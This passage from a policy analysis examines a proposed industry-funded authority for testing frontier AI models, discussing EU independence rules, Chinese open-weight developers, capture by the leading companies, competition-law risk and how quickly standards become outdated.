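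Funding could be a more immediate problem in Europe. The EU Code requires an outside evaluator to be financially independent of the developer. If Heron's developer paid a third of the authority's budget, the AI Office could reasonably refuse to count the authority's test as an outside evaluation. The AI Office would be more likely to accept the test if the authority only certified testers and left the testing to firms with many clients besides Heron's developer. Funding the authority through a fixed levy that no company could reduce or withhold would also help, although the AI Office might still not consider it enough.

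Foreign governments can accept some industry-funded work. The authority could open its logs to British and Canadian inspectors, following the model of the chemicals agreement. This would probably reassure their governments more than a famous chief executive would.

Two of the three founders, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call in November, along with Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Google and the US government did not sign. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, and the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

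### Chinese developers

Hassabis wants the same rules for Chinese models but didn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit them for testing. Making testing a condition of entering the US market would work best on a company that sells a closed model to American customers. It would have much less effect on a company that publishes its model's weights, because people could still download the model even if Washington stopped American cloud companies from offering it.

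Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. He is unlikely to want a 30-day American review, even if it brings prestige.

A Chinese developer would also have reason to distrust the testers. It could keep its weights and let the authority query the model, but Americans would still learn a month before release what the model could do. If Beijing asked for the same access to Heron, Washington would almost certainly refuse.

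*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sets out three possible groups for writing standards: the countries that signed the Seoul declaration on AI safety, a group built around the United States and China, and a globally inclusive group. Members of the first could share secrets most easily, but it would leave out Chinese developers. The other two would include China, but their members would have to withhold their secret test questions about biology and hacking.

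A more modest arrangement seems possible sooner. The authority could publish its method and some harmless questions, and Chinese testers could use them in China. The World Internet Conference report called for comparable evaluations, so at least some Chinese experts might be interested. American and British institutes could run the secret tests once the weights were public, as they did with Kimi K3. Those results would come too late to prevent a dangerous release, but they would show defenders what to prepare for.

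### Would the leading companies control it?

Aidan Gomez has complained that the leading American laboratories want to write the rules, and his complaint applies more strongly to the new authority than to Hassabis's original plan. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg also criticised self-regulation in September. Clegg had complained in 2024 about having to satisfy too many governments, but he evidently doesn't think the companies should supervise themselves instead.

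Large companies could benefit from influencing how a test is run, even if nobody rigs the scores. Suppose a model called Heron finds many flaws when given ten attempts but few when given one, while a rival's model does about equally well either way. If Heron's developer persuades the authority to allow only one attempt, Heron will look less dangerous and may need fewer safeguards. The developer could defend the limit as a way to save money.

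A mostly independent board is a reasonable answer. If an 11-member board had six independent experts, three company representatives, one government official and one open-source developer, the companies would need three more votes for a majority. The board's independence would depend largely on who chose the experts and whether the experts hoped to work for a laboratory later. Nobody has announced whether the private authority will keep Hassabis's board.

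The companies' own safety frameworks are also a poor starting point for a shared standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions. A standard that combined them could repeat all three weaknesses while appearing official.

Small developers worry more about being shut out. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. A threshold based on capability protects a ten-person company from paying for tests it doesn't need, but it also lets the leading developers write the standard before others join. An open-weight developer might then face a test built around filters and account monitoring, which it can't impose on people who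 run the model themselves. Giving open-source developers a seat from the start, as Hassabis proposed, would reduce this problem.

How the authority charges its members will also matter. Suppose it costs $100 million a year and has four members, three with $20 billion in annual revenue and one with $500 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $25 million, which is 5% of the smallest member's revenue but 0.125% of each larger member's. If they paid in proportion to revenue, the smallest would pay about $830,000. But the large companies would then provide nearly all the money and might expect more influence in return.

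### Competition law

Competitors who meet to agree on when they may release products take a legal risk. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of colluding to make their products worse and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

The risk depends on what the authority does, and the rules that would make it most effective are also the most likely to get its members sued. An agreement to give every model ten attempts per program leaves each company free to release whatever it likes, but an agreement not to sell Heron or its rival until both have better filters restricts supply, even if it makes the public safer.

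The Center for AI Safety suggests that the White House Accord might work as the exemption from competition law that Amodei wants, because the signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards. The accord would be a weak defence, since it isn't legally enforceable and wouldn't stop a customer from suing. American courts have protected some self-regulation in the securities industry from competition law because a government agency supervised it. By going ahead without government oversight, the companies may have given up their best legal protection and some public trust.

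### Standards written too early

A standard can also go out of date quickly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparative analysis from Oxford University, found that international standards are often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI, and don't keep up with its development. Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". If a new model appeared every eight weeks and the authority took six months to revise a test, about three generations would be tested with the old version.

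Hassabis says testing should be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". His plan would make tests compulsory only after they had worked in the voluntary stage, which would give testers time to find faults like the one in Singapore's maths scoring. The Oxford analysis recommends combining the systematic approach of international standards with the newer methods in developers' own frameworks. In practice, the authority could keep its definitions and reporting rules stable for years and replace the hacking tasks every few months.

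The authority could weaken its test as easily as it updates it. A month before Heron's release, it could raise its threshold from 50 flaws to 80 and call the change a technical improvement. FINRA needs the government's approval to change its rules, but the private authority would need no one's. It could at least publish the reason for each change and run the old test alongside the new one on the next model. If Heron crossed the old threshold but not the new one, everyone could see that the change had let it through.
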